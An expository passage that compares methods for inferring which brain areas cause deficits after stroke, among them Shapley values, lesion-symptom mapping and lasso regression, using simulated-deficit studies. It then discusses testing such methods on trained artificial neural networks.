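Shapley values account for combinations of damage, but they require scores for combinations that no patient has. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions. They had only 77 patients with damage on the left and 72 on the right, so they trained a machine-learning model on these patients to predict the score for every combination. Shapley values for patients therefore depend partly on that model's predictions, whereas in a network every score can come from an actual lesion.

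In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used simulated deficits to test four methods of inferring which brain areas cause a deficit. They took the lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and chose in advance which one or two areas would cause the deficit. Two methods analyzed each area separately. One correlated the amount of damage with performance, and the other, lesion-symptom mapping, compared patients with and without damage to the area. The other two methods analyzed all the areas together. One measured how much worse a machine-learning model predicted performance without information about an area, and the other estimated Shapley values.

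The table gives the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not contributing. In the first column, the deficit was all or nothing. In the second, it grew with the amount of damage. In the third, performance depended on the average condition of two areas.

| Method | One area, all or nothing | One area, graded | Two areas, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 33 | 29 | 19 |
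| Lesion-symptom mapping | 48 | 46 | 33 |
| Machine-learning prediction | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 95 | 64 |

When there was one critical area, all four methods found it every time. The low scores came from false alarms. In the all-or-nothing case, correlation wrongly included about 28 of the 40 irrelevant areas, and lesion-symptom mapping about 21. Correcting lesion-symptom mapping for the total size of each patient's lesion raised its accuracy to 71 per cent in the first column and 62 per cent in the second. With two critical areas and graded damage, the Shapley method also produced many false alarms, but it attributed only 19 per cent of the total contribution to irrelevant areas, compared with almost 90 per cent for the two simpler methods.

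The comparison probably favours the methods that consider all areas together. Zavaglia and colleagues trained the models behind these methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate result, which is possible only when the right answer is known. The simulated deficits were also much simpler than real ones.

Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, analysed data from 180 stroke patients with lasso regression, which considers all brain regions together but gives most of them a weight of zero. They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time on a random 120 of the patients. When damage to a single region caused a simulated deficit, the method identified that region almost perfectly. But when they analysed the patients' real scores for attention and for copying or constructing figures, the selected regions varied drastically from one sample to the next.

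One reason may be that real abilities depend on many regions. Another is that analyzing all the areas together still yields only correlations. If a stroke always damages two areas together, both predict the deficit equally well, and no statistical analysis of those patients can show which one matters.

In a larger comparison, *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 simulated analyses with lesions from 959 stroke patients. Methods that tested each voxel separately found the target more often and covered more of it, but a method that considered the voxels together scored better on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the result and the target, divided by their combined size. Suppose the target has 100 voxels. A result of 300 voxels that includes the whole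 target has a Dice coefficient of 0.5. A result of 60 voxels, all within the target, covers 60 per cent of it but has a coefficient of 0.75.

Moore and colleagues did not test Shapley values, so their results don't directly contradict those of Zavaglia and colleagues. In their larger comparison, directly correcting for total lesion volume improved every measure of accuracy, although Mah and colleagues had argued that correcting for lesion size would add a new distortion. Large and varied samples of patients also improved accuracy.

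### Testing the methods on networks first

Simulated deficits show whether a method can recover an answer that researchers built in. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) warns that researchers tend to build in simple answers of the kind they expect, and proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks instead. Nobody knows in advance how such a network solves its task, but researchers can check any explanation by changing the network and measuring the effect.

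Lindsay suggests grading each test of a method on four levels. At the lowest level, the method gives no interpretable result. At the second, it gives a general intuition but nothing precise enough to test. At the third, the result suggests a specific experiment, and at the highest, the experiment confirms it. For example, an analysis might separate a network's activity into patterns related to the identity of a handwritten digit and patterns related to visual noise in the image. If this is correct, removing the noise patterns should help the network to recognise digits. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and reporting every result, so that failures are not left out.

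Lindsay argues that researchers can test a method on a network even if it works differently from a brain, as long as it meets the method's assumptions, just as they can apply the same method to two species that solve a task in different ways. A network is also a closer substitute for a brain than the games-console processor that Jonas and Kording lesioned, because its units work more like neurons. But a method that works on a network may not work on a brain. Most networks have no random noise, for instance, so they are unsuitable for testing methods that rely on shared noise between neurons.

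Lindsay's list of methods to test focuses on analyzing recorded activity, but the same approach would suit the lesion-inference methods used on stroke patients. An experimenter could make stroke-like lesions in a topographic network and give such a method data on only the damage and the resulting deficits. The experimenter could then lesion the units the method identified, separately and together, while sparing everything around them. If the network still performed the task, the method would have picked out units that merely lay near the important ones.
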